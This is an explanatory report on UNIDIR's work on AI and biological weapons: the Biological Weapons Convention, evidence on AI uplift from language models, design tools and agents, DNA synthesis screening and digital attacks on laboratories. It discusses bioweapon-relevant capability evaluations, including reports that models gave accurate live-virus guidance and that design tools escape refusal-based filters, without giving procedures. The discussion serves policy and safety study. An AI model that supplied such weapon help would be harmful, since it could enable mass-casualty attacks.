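# UNIDIR's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme on AI, Converging Technologies and Biological Weapons

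## UNIDIR's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme and the treaty it studies

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, based in Geneva. Its Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme studies nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the treaties that restrict them. Since 2020, UNIDIR researchers have also written about how new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), affects the risk of biological weapons. They write mainly for the diplomats responsible for the Biological Weapons Convention (the Convention), the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons.

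### The institute

The President of France proposed UNIDIR in 1978, at a special session of the UN General Assembly. The UN opened it in Geneva in 1980 as part of its training and research institute, and the Assembly made it autonomous in 1982 (United Nations, 1991). A board of trustees reviews its work plan and budget, and UNIDIR lists Americans, Russians, Chinese and Indians among the members. The director reports to the General Assembly every year. Robin Geiss has held the post since April 2021.

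UNIDIR's *Who We Are* describes the institute as "voluntarily funded", and UNIDIR (2020) named Member States as the main contributors. The governments whose treaties the institute studies therefore also provide most of its funding.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme is one of five at UNIDIR. Its head is James Revill, who also covers the Space Security Programme, according to UNIDIR's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* page. Revill wrote a doctorate on the evolution of the Convention, according to the author note in Revill and Lennane (2022), and is credited on much of the programme's biological work. Besides the reports, UNIDIR keeps a database of national laws and other measures that implement the Convention, and teaches an advanced course on the treaty. In July 2023 it ran a two-day conference in Geneva with the World Health Organization and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).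 More than 80 people from 30 countries attended in person, and another 334 attended online.

### The Convention

The Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) describes a biological weapon as generally having two parts: an agent (a disease-causing organism or a toxin) and a means of delivering it to people, animals or plants. Under Article I, the States parties (the countries that have joined) promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also covers weapons and equipment for using such agents in a hostile way. It does not explicitly ban using biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already covered, but UNODA says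 the Convention effectively prohibits it.

This prohibition depends on the intended purpose of an agent or piece of equipment. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but growing it to attack people breaks the treaty. The ban covers toxins and agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to a toxin designed with AI in 2026 just as it would have to one from a 1970s fermenter. But nearly everything in the field is dual use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and hostile ends, and an outsider cannot tell what a fermenter's owner intends by looking at it.

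UNODA counts 189 States parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the number at 190 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. UNODA's figure appears correct, because the guide *Biological Weapons Convention* gave 187 as of September 2024, and two accessions bring the total to 189.

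The Convention has a very small administration for a treaty with so many members. According to the same guide, its annual budget is just over 2.1 million US dollars. An Implementation Support Unit inside UNODA's Geneva office services the meetings and collects the paperwork, as the Convention has no organisation of its own. States parties split the cost using the UN's usual scale of assessments. UNODA, which is encouraging the remaining countries to join, estimates that membership would cost Djibouti 21 dollars and Israel 11,922 dollars.

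The Convention also has no system of verification, meaning a way to gather and assess information to judge whether a State is keeping its obligations. It does have confidence-building measures, under which States parties report on themselves. Since a 1986 decision, they are supposed to submit forms by 15 April each year on matters such as their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine plants. The World Health Organization and its counterparts for food and animal health could help clear up a suspicious event, but UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* points out that they can only supply expert information, not a finding on compliance.

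Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports from the Convention's meetings, concedes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that people often call the Convention weak for these reasons. Guthrie replies that biological weapons did not become widespread in the past half-century, although many had feared they would, and that the Convention had a major part in that. The limited spread is hard to dispute, but the Convention's part in it is harder to establish because nobody can observe the same fifty years without the treaty.

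States parties review the Convention about every five years. At the 2022 review conference, they set up the Working Group to negotiate ways of strengthening the treaty. Its seven topics include scientific and technological developments. They also include compliance and verification, which States parties had not formally discussed for 20 years. Earlier negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. The Working Group decides by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a text. Its last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026, and the group must report to the next review conference in 2027.

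### Terms

A large language model is a general-purpose AI system that has learned from text and can answer questions, plan and troubleshoot. Familiar chatbots run on these models. A biological design tool is narrower. It has learned from biological data and predicts or designs molecules such as proteins. UNIDIR also calls this a "biodesign tool", as in the title of its November 2025 event, *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges*. A beginner can ask a language model to explain a laboratory technique in plain words, while a design tool's output is mostly useful to someone who already knows how to make and test a molecule.

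Convergence is the combining of separate technologies to do what none can do alone. In UNIDIR's texts, it usually means combining biology with AI, automation and digital networks. In an ordinary example, a drug company uses software to propose a protein, orders the DNA from a supplier, and has robots run the tests and send the results back to the software.

Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with an AI tool than with the other resources they already have. If a would-be weapon maker could have done just as much with a search engine and a textbook, the uplift is zero, however good the model's answers look.

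Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, such as noticing early that a cell culture is going wrong. To the extent that a lack of this skill, rather than a lack of information, stops people from making biological weapons, an AI system that supplies text should help them less than its test scores suggest.

### The body of work

In order, the UNIDIR texts and projects that bear on the subject are these:

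- 2020: UNIDIR's *Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences*, by Warmbrod, Revill and Connell, a report on new developments in biology.
- June 2021: a report on how States parties could organise a regular review of science and technology.
- 2022 to 2024: a run of reports on verification, from Revill and Lennane through Revill's *Verifying the BWC: A Primer* (2023) to two collections of options and opinions in late 2024.
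- September 2025: Mazeaud and Kastelic's *Cyberbiosecurity: A Matter of International Peace and Security?*, on protecting biological data, laboratories and production systems against digital attack.
- Since 2025: technical briefs for diplomats, which UNIDIR runs with the Implementation Support Unit.
- 2025 to 2028: the Science and Technology Watchtower, a project that tracks new technology for its effects on disarmament.

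The European Union funds the Watchtower, a UNIDIR project that covers conventional arms, weapons of mass destruction, and information and communications technology. UNIDIR says the project involves continuous horizon scanning, plus research and events that connect scientists with the States negotiating on disarmament. It was officially launched on 27 October 2025, alongside the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York. The cyberbiosecurity paper had come out seven weeks earlier, but its abstract presents it as part of the project, so the Watchtower is not sharply separated from the programme's ordinary output.

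Under the Watchtower, UNIDIR is building three networks of outside experts. Jonathan Forman and Una Jakob co-chair the one for chemical and biological weapons. Forman also had a role in a 2024 exercise in Trieste, where scientists from all five UN regional groups acted out a meeting of a scientific advisory body for the Convention, with AI as the test topic. The report on that exercise, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), cites UNIDIR's 2021 study. When UNIDIR (2026) announced the networks in January, it promised that they would test methods of monitoring technology and publish "periodic assessments". The chemical and biological network does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

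The technical briefs are events, mostly online, at which specialists talk to diplomats and take their questions. UNIDIR's *Technical Briefs series on emerging technologies and the Biological Weapons Convention* is meant to inform the Working Group's discussions of science and help prepare for a science and technology review mechanism, a proposed standing arrangement for giving States parties expert advice. The session of 26 November 2025 covered biological design tools. The next session on AI, on 5 February 2026, covered "frontier" systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In August 2026 UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held two more discussions alongside the Working Group's ninth session, one on the design of an advisory body and the other on practical tools. UNIDIR (2026) published a summary of both in September.

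### What is missing, and whose views these are

As of 20 May 2026, none of the thirteen items on UNIDIR's *Chemical and biological weapons* publication list had AI as its main subject. The items date from December 2022 to September 2025. Three concern a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, one is a guide to a review of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and most of the others deal with verification, transparency, education and biosecurity. The cyberbiosecurity paper, the newest on the list, is the closest to the subject of AI.

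A little has appeared since then. The September summary touches on AI in several places. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, which UNIDIR published on 25 November, treats AI-enabled risks as one part of a range that also includes risks to agriculture and materiel (military equipment and supplies). Khotcholava argues that measures to strengthen the Convention must cover the whole range.

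Even the 2020 report, the earliest item in the series, came out under a different part of the institute, the Security and Technology Programme, which works on threats from digital transformation, according to UNIDIR's *Security and Technology* page. Revill, then a researcher in the weapons of mass destruction programme, was a co-author. UNIDIR's general work on AI also sits outside the programme. In June 2026 UNIDIR (2026) presented a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security as its permanent platform for AI governance. The weapons of mass destruction programme's analysis is therefore rather scattered. A reader who wants to know what its researchers think about uplift has to combine a report that predates the current generation of AI, a few papers on neighbouring subjects, and events where guests did most of the talking.

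UNIDIR's reports carry a standard disclaimer. *Stakeholder perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Zhang and Garzón Maceda, 2023), for instance, states that its views are "the sole responsibility of the individual authors" and need not match those of the UN, UNIDIR, its staff or its sponsors. Sometimes the authors are not UNIDIR staff. For *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (2024), UNIDIR put the same three questions to experts from India, Canada, Russia and the United States and printed the four sets of answers, each as its author's own view.

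China and Effective Giving, a philanthropic organisation, paid for Revill's verification primer, and China is also a party to the talks that the primer was meant to inform. Opposing delegations may well ask whether the money shaped the text, though the funding alone does not show that it did.

The technical briefs are less closely tied to UNIDIR. The four speakers listed for UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), the February session, came from the European Union's AI Office, the Future of Life Institute (an advocacy group concerned with AI risk), Concordia AI and the University of Cambridge, and the moderator came from the Implementation Support Unit. Recommendations from such speakers are their own or their employers'.

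The Secretary-General's report to the General Assembly, the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), covers AI and biology at the Assembly's request. As an official UN text, it has a standing that no UNIDIR paper has, but it does not commit any government. Only the States parties can do that, and even the paragraphs they have approved in the Working Group are provisional until they adopt the group's report as a whole.

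The views in UNIDIR's news items are the hardest to attribute. In its January 2026 article on the Watchtower launch, UNIDIR wrote of "AI tools that democratize access to hazardous designs", which is a strong claim about uplift. The claim comes just after a passage quoting experts from the launch event, but it has no named source or supporting evidence. It could be the view of a speaker, the programme or whoever wrote the article.

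## How AI could change the making of biological weapons, and by how much

UNIDIR's unsourced statement about AI "democratizing" access concerns how many people could make a biological weapon. AI might also help a skilled team design a more harmful one, but that needs separate evidence. UNIDIR's longest discussion of either problem is still the 2020 report by Warmbrod, Revill and Connell, published more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

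### The 2020 report

UNIDIR's 2020 report identifies the technologies that its three authors expected to reshape the life sciences over the next decade: reading, writing and editing DNA; nanotechnology (tools that work at the scale of 1 to 100 billionths of a metre); and big data, with machine learning and AI. It then examines their effect on five fields of research: immunology, neuroscience, human genetics and reproduction, agriculture, and infectious disease.

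The report's clearest numbers are for the price of reading DNA, which it puts at about 1 million dollars per megabase (a million letters) in 2003 and one cent in 2019. It puts the price of reading a human genome at more than 10 million dollars in 2003 and about 1,000 dollars in 2019. The two 2003 figures are hard to reconcile, because a human genome has about 3,000 megabases and would have cost 3 billion dollars to read even once at the megabase price. That price is probably too high, though the price of reading DNA certainly fell steeply. The report also gives an example closer to weapons. Sequencing the anthrax strains from the 2001 attacks in the United States took three months and several thousand dollars, while by 2020 a typical microbiologist could read a genome of that size in an afternoon for about 200 dollars.

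Cheap sequencing helps an investigator at least as much as an attacker, and reading a genome is a long way from producing an organism and spreading it. Writing and editing DNA matter more for weapons, but the paper gave no comparable prices for them. It noted that companies were selling the gene-editing method CRISPR within months of the first papers on it. It also cited an argument that cheap editing would attract States and groups with little money, while richer States could use it to improve old weapons or create new ones. Most of the later debate about AI is divided between the same two concerns.

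UNIDIR's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme noted that sequencing had produced huge sets of genetic information, which machine learning could search for patterns linked to disease. A vaccine developer wants to know why one strain is more harmful than another, and so might someone planning an attack. The programme was also concerned that machine learning for protein engineering could identify toxins and bioregulators (substances that control processes in the body) for hostile use. It added that automation reduces human oversight, so an algorithm that was biased or had been tampered with might go unnoticed. It also expected benefits from AI. Forensic scientists were already using machine learning to recognise organisms that do not occur naturally, and public health agencies had found such analysis useful against COVID-19.

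The authors drew all this together in a matrix, with a possible consequence for each pairing of a technology and a field:

| Field | Reading, writing and editing DNA | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunology | Engineered immune deficiency or autoimmunity | Carriers aimed at parts of the immune system | Predicting who is susceptible |
| Neuroscience | Gene editing in the living nervous system | Nanoweapons aimed at the nervous system | Mind control |
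| Reproduction | Adding or deleting inherited genes | Selecting particular sperm | Fertility algorithms |
| Agriculture | Engineered crop diseases | Sensor crops | Drones for forecasting and for analysing labour and pests |
| Infectious disease | Organisms combined from several others | Nanobots that detect infection early | Genetics of pandemic viruses |

The matrix gives no likelihoods or dates, and it mixes weapons with plainly useful applications such as early detection of infection. "Mind control" is the most speculative entry. The chapter on neuroscience discusses drugs and toxins that might incapacitate people or change their behaviour, but it describes no way for AI to control minds. Nanoweapons and nanobots were also far beyond any example in the report. Predicting susceptibility is ordinary medical research, but the report also suggests that such data could help someone develop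 ethnically targeted weapons. It cites a 2004 text by the International Committee of the Red Cross for this and gives no example of such a weapon. The infectious disease entries have the firmest basis, because laboratories had altered dangerous viruses for research by 2011 and scientists were tracking the genetics of a pandemic virus when the report went to print.

The warning about protein engineering has held up well, but the report's discussion of AI doesn't mention systems that could answer a beginner's questions.

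### Two routes to uplift

Later researchers usually treat language models and biological design tools as separate risks. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), for example, considers language models as a source of information and planning, and design tools as a way to create new biological artefacts. It describes the research on both as immature and often speculative, and concludes that the AI of the time posed no immediate risk.

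A language model could help at any stage where a person is stuck because they need something explained. It can suggest why an experiment failed or what order to do the work in. Novices have the most to gain, provided they can tell a good answer from a bad one. A design tool helps at one stage, choosing a molecule or sequence, and mainly benefits trained users.

The two also need different safeguards. Zakaria (2026) pointed out in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a set of slides from the research institute RAND Europe, that existing rules for AI rely on content filters and on models refusing harmful requests, which don't suit software that works directly on genetic sequences. Developers can build many design tools with modest computing power and public data, and they cannot recall a tool once they have released it openly.

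The US National Academies judged that current or near-term AI tools could design biomolecules, including toxins, according to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*. They judged that these tools could not modify a known pathogen to make it more harmful or design a virus from nothing, and they knew of no data that could train a model to do so. They also stressed that a digital design would still be difficult to make in a laboratory.

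Part of that assessment was soon out of date. In September 2025, scientists reported using AI to design complete genomes for new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and then building them. Many worked, and some outperformed their natural relatives, according to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange. Bacteriophages are not dangerous to people and are far simpler than most human pathogens, but the result shows that a trained team with a good laboratory can get a working virus from an AI design.

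AI agents are now bringing language models and design tools together. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an agent as a language model that can plan, remember and run other software by itself. Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people will soon put biological questions to an agent, which will run a set of narrow tools and explain the results in ordinary language. Zakaria similarly argued that a tool being hard to use offers little protection once a general-purpose model can operate it.

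This has partly happened. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its general-purpose model Claude had designed protein binders for 14 targets, as Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported. Binders are molecules that attach to a chosen target, and designing them is a normal step in making a drug. Until recently, a biologist would have needed specialised software and the skill to run it to do this work.

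### The November 2025 brief and the index of design tools

The speakers at UNIDIR's technical brief on design tools on 26 November 2025 were Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, Geoffrey Otim of SynBio Africa and Yensi Flores Bueso of University College Cork. They discussed what the tools could do, how people might misuse them, how international policy was responding and what this meant for strengthening the Convention. They also made recommendations, but UNIDIR's event page has a recording and no written list of them.

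Nelson and Zakaria came from the two organisations that had produced the most systematic survey of these tools, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. According to Zakaria's slides, the team defined eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties, then searched for tools in each. It found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and narrowed these to 57 of the most advanced, from 24 countries. For each of the 57, it recorded the release date, place of origin, maturity, availability, capabilities relevant to misuse, and the stage of making a weapon at which the tool might help. It then calculated a composite score for each tool from this assessment.

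RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be assessed case by case. It found no immediate need for action on the other 29. At least eight of the Red tools (more than 60%) were open source. Most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

The "nearly one in four" on Zakaria's slides is a share of the tools that the team had selected for being advanced. The 13 tools it counts are only about 1% of the 1,131 that the team found. The score helps decide which tools deserve closer testing. It does not measure how much a real user could do with one, and a tool rated Red might give very little help to a person without a laboratory. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static, and is building an observatory to track new tools. The index is good evidence that worrying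 capabilities exist and that many are freely available, but much weaker evidence about who could use them.

### Remarks credited to Revill

A page on Digital Watch, a website about digital policy, seems to quote Revill, who heads the programme. Under Revill's name, it lists the points that AI could increase access to biological weapons and that a viable weapon would still need additional information, skills and resources.

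Software generated that page from a recording and mislabelled the event as a session of a UN trade conference. The speakers and subject match an online meeting of 14 November 2023, the first stage of the exercise that ended in Trieste. The agenda from the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), *Virtual Meeting on a Scientific Advisory Body* (2023), lists Revill as rapporteur for the morning session, who was to give observations after the discussion. Several points under Revill's name also appear on the page under the names of earlier speakers, so Revill was probably summing up what others had said. The meeting was not public. The organisers' account, IAP's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*, attributes nothing to Revill and notes that the Chatham House Rule applied, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The 2020 report is a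 much safer guide to Revill's views, though it has two other authors and is six years old.

### Do biological weapons still need considerable resources and expertise?

UNIDIR's 2020 report contains one direct judgement on difficulty: "Significant biological weapons will still likely require considerable resources and expertise." The report gives no evidence for this and does not define "significant". If "significant" means able to harm many people, a maker would have to create an agent, produce it in quantity and deliver it. No public experiment tests all of these steps, but researchers have tested parts of them.

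*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of the expertise part. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence but involved no dangerous pathogen. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

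Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Neither this difference nor the differences on individual tasks were statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% of people succeeding with a model and 55.3% without.

This result is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with a model and 19% without. So few people succeeded that the trial had, by their later calculation, only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a model makes success less likely) to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Those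 models therefore seem unlikely to have a large effect on the average novice, but a modest effect is quite possible.

How long the result will hold depends partly on why participants failed. When participants were assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model would make fewer of these errors. Other difficulties had more to do with manual skill and visual judgement. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells. Participants got access to the newest model only four days before the trial ended, in August 2025, so the result describes systems that are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

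Brent and McKelvey (2025), two RAND researchers, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, and to earlier efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. They think much of the knowledge that makes such projects succeed can be put into words, and that a language model can supply it. To test this, they questioned three models from 2024 and report that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus.

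The bomb-maker is a single case, from chemistry rather than biology, and people who tried something similar and failed are harder to find and count. The dialogues show that a model can write accurate instructions, but not that a beginner could follow them, and most of Hong and colleagues' participants got stuck at that step. The user's expertise also matters, because an expert can steer a model towards a correct answer and recognise it, while a novice may accept a wrong one.

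But the trial also gives some support to Brent and McKelvey. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it with online text and videos and several weeks to practise. Tacit knowledge was therefore a weaker barrier than expected on that task, even without a language model. The overall completion rates of 5% and 7% are evidence against Brent and McKelvey, as is the help participants received. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. A person working alone and in secret would have none of that help, so the trial did not test the "considerable resources" half of the 2020 judgement.

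AI companies have information about newer models that outsiders lack, and their decisions on access give some idea of how they judge the risk. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic does not offer protein design and other research-biology capabilities for general use in its most capable model. The company evidently considers the danger serious enough to withhold these capabilities from ordinary customers. But this is a precaution and does not measure what a novice or an expert could do with the model. It also does not affect the design tools that anyone can download.

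On this evidence, the 2020 judgement still looks right for a lone beginner, though it becomes less certain with each new generation of models. It is also less certain for a small group that includes one trained biologist, who could catch a model's mistakes and already has the manual skills. Neither the trial nor the dialogues tested such a person working with AI in a laboratory.

The judgement was never very reassuring about States, because many of them already have the resources and expertise, and several ran biological weapons programmes during the Cold War. AI might help a State work faster or find designs that its scientists would not have found, and the bacteriophage work suggests that the second is realistic. Nobody knows how large the gain would be, because a trial with novices cannot measure it and the index of design tools scores the software rather than the people using it.

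## Where existing rules fall short

### Article I and the design file

UNIDIR's 2020 report concluded that "no new developments fall outside of the BWC definition of biological weapons". Article I bans agents by purpose, which the report calls an "intent-based prohibition", so the ban can cover the products of technologies that the treaty's drafters did not foresee.

The claim is a little too broad as worded. The same report's matrix of future dangers includes "nanoweapons" aimed at the nervous system, which Article I would cover only if they used a biological agent or toxin. But the claim holds for any agent or toxin that AI might help someone make.

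The Convention is harder to apply to the steps before an agent exists. Suppose a researcher uses a design tool to predict toxic proteins, purely to test safety software, and keeps the file. The purpose is peaceful, so there is no breach. The file is also not an agent, toxin, weapon or piece of equipment, the things Article I lists. If the researcher later sold it to a group planning an attack, the purpose would change but the file would still not be an agent. A prosecutor might treat the sale as help in developing a weapon, but would need a national law to charge anyone, because the Convention binds States and not individuals. A general-purpose model raises the same problem on a larger scale. Its developer and nearly all its users have no hostile aim, and Article I does not require the developer to keep it away from the few who do.

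*Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), an entry in a biosecurity competition sponsored by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, calls for expanding the definition of biological weapons. Design files are probably the best reason to do so, since a person can now do some of the work towards a weapon without handling anything named in the treaty.

In *The INTENT Framework*, an entry in the same competition, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) concluded that the intent-based definition is "resilient and future-proof". They think States need a way to apply it, and propose tiered risk assessment. They have the better case, because a ban on dangerous files or models as such would also cover the ones that vaccine developers use. But a rule about purpose requires someone to check purposes, and the Convention has no system for that.

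### The other articles

UNIDIR's 2020 report also listed what new technology could do to other parts of the treaty. It did not label every effect as good or bad, but the direction is usually clear:

| Article | What States parties promise | Effect of new technology | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Not to transfer banned items or help others make them | Digital data and easier DNA writing are hard to cover with existing export controls | Weakens |
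| IV | To prohibit and prevent biological weapons on their own territory | Some States may need to reassess whether their measures are enough | Weakens, unless national laws keep up |
| VI | To cooperate if the UN Security Council investigates a suspected breach | DNA sequencing and big data supply more evidence for or against an allegation | Strengthens |
| VII | To help a State that a breach has put in danger | Faster and better responses to outbreaks, which could also make an attack less damaging | Strengthens |
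| X | To exchange materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes | Digital data change how scientists share their work and collaborate | Mostly strengthens |

Articles III and X are in tension here. Customs officers can stop a shipment of cultures but not a download, and when a developer releases a tool openly, there is no individual transfer for a government to license. The same downloads let scientists in poorer countries work with the best data available. A government that restricts a dataset to comply with Article III can therefore expect complaints under Article X.

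The gains under Articles VI and VII depend on politics in the Security Council. A complaint under Article VI goes to the Council, and the duty to assist under Article VII begins only when the Council decides that a breach has put a State in danger. Any of the five permanent members can veto Council action under either article, however good the genetic evidence is.

Article IV matters most for AI, because States control companies and individuals through national law. That includes the companies that make DNA to order.

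### DNA synthesis screening

A digital design can't harm anyone until someone makes the physical molecule, and laboratories often buy the DNA for this from a supplier. In DNA synthesis screening, the supplier checks who is ordering and whether the sequence is dangerous. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Government and industry have added to it since then, mostly in reaction to events.

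In 2020 the main safeguard was voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of suppliers, agreed to screen sequences and customers and to ship only to verified institutions. UNIDIR estimated that they made up about 80% of the world's providers and warned that someone could exploit the other 20%.

That figure looks doubtful as a count of companies. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. One is for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, which would be an odd goal if four in five suppliers already did so in 2020. The goal also covers makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, which may explain part of the difference. Alternatively, the 2020 figure may have been the consortium's share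 of the market.

*AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a forum post that predates California's law, reported that no country legally required suppliers to screen. California's governor signed that state's law, AB 1864, on 30 September 2026, according to Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), companies may not make or sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the state unless they follow the federal screening framework of September 2024 and publicly attest that they do. The law treats "should" in the framework as "must". Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to 5,000 dollars per day of violation. The law sets no general starting date, so by California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

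The law also fixes the 2024 framework as the only valid version unless the legislature amends it. The White House replaced that framework on 5 November, five weeks after the law was signed. Suppliers may now have to meet the old text for customers in California and a new one for federally funded customers.

The new federal policy is stricter, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Anyone who receives federal funding for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

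- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a later administration could revise it.

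Biosecurity experts gave the new US rules on synthetic DNA a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the funding for its new work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that the minimum length leaves a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only in the United States and leaves out benchtop machines already in use. Gronvall also pointed out that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

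Congress could extend the screening duty to cover every buyer. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would make screening compulsory for all suppliers selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate and House bills and pass the result early in its next term. It also wants NIST to test screeners against sequences designed with AI. Compulsory screening may still work poorly, because a screener that looks for close matches to known threats could miss a new sequence that does the same thing.

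The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives, according to Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins expects that American rules on market access could spread screening abroad faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but the rules would do little about a small company that sells only in its own country.

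### Digital attacks on laboratories

Screening depends on the supplier's own computers working as they should. *Cyberbiosecurity* (Mazeaud and Kastelic, 2025) examines what could happen if they don't. The paper, produced jointly by UNIDIR's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme and its Security and Technology Programme, defines cyberbiosecurity as the practices that address digital threats to systems where the digital and biological domains meet, but notes that there is no agreed definition.

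The paper distinguishes accidents from attacks. In an accident, a software fault or a careless employee might put the genome of a highly dangerous virus online. An attacker poses a passive threat by only watching and copying data, and an active threat by changing how a system works. Attackers can use passive access to prepare for active interference.

The subject has become more pressing because laboratories are increasingly automated. Some "cloud labs" let customers plan experiments remotely and have robots carry them out without live supervision. The number of laboratories to protect is also growing. Mazeaud and Kastelic cite an estimate of 51 highest-containment laboratories, with 18 more planned or under way.

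In one of their minor examples, someone feeds false sensor readings to a farm facility and damages a year's crop. In a severe one, an intruder alters an automated production line so that its product no longer works or becomes harmful. Intruders could also stop a laboratory from supplying vaccines in a pandemic, disable the systems that contain deadly pathogens, or tamper with orders for synthetic DNA.

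These severe cases are hypothetical, though the one about DNA orders draws on published research. The real attacks the paper mentions mostly hit hospitals and other health services, along with drug research organisations during the COVID-19 pandemic. The paper makes a good case that the weakness exists, but does not estimate how likely anyone is to use it for mass harm.

A digital attack would also raise a question about Article I that the 2020 report did not consider. A State that hacked a foreign laboratory and caused a pathogen to escape would never have made or held the pathogen. Lawyers could argue over whether it had "acquired" a biological weapon, even though the effect would be much the same as using one.

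Mazeaud and Kastelic found that UN forums on digital security had given the subject only "tangential attention", and that the Convention's meetings had given it little. The mentions they cite from the Convention are slight, and include a Canadian paper mentioning American projects, a Russian one summarising a conference panel and a European Union one noting a conference in Germany. States have agreed 11 voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace. Some protect critical infrastructure, but they do not necessarily address laboratories or drug production.

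At the national level, UNIDIR's database of laws showed some cyberbiosecurity measure in 20 of the 187 States parties at the time. That count may overstate the protection in place. France has specific data rules to prevent the loss or theft of microorganisms and toxins, but Pakistan's entry is a general law on electronic crime that "may include" biotechnology systems. Protection is also weak in the United States, where biotechnology has no critical-infrastructure designation of its own. Members of Congress therefore proposed a bill in September 2026 to have the country's cybersecurity agency protect it as if it had one, according to Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber*.

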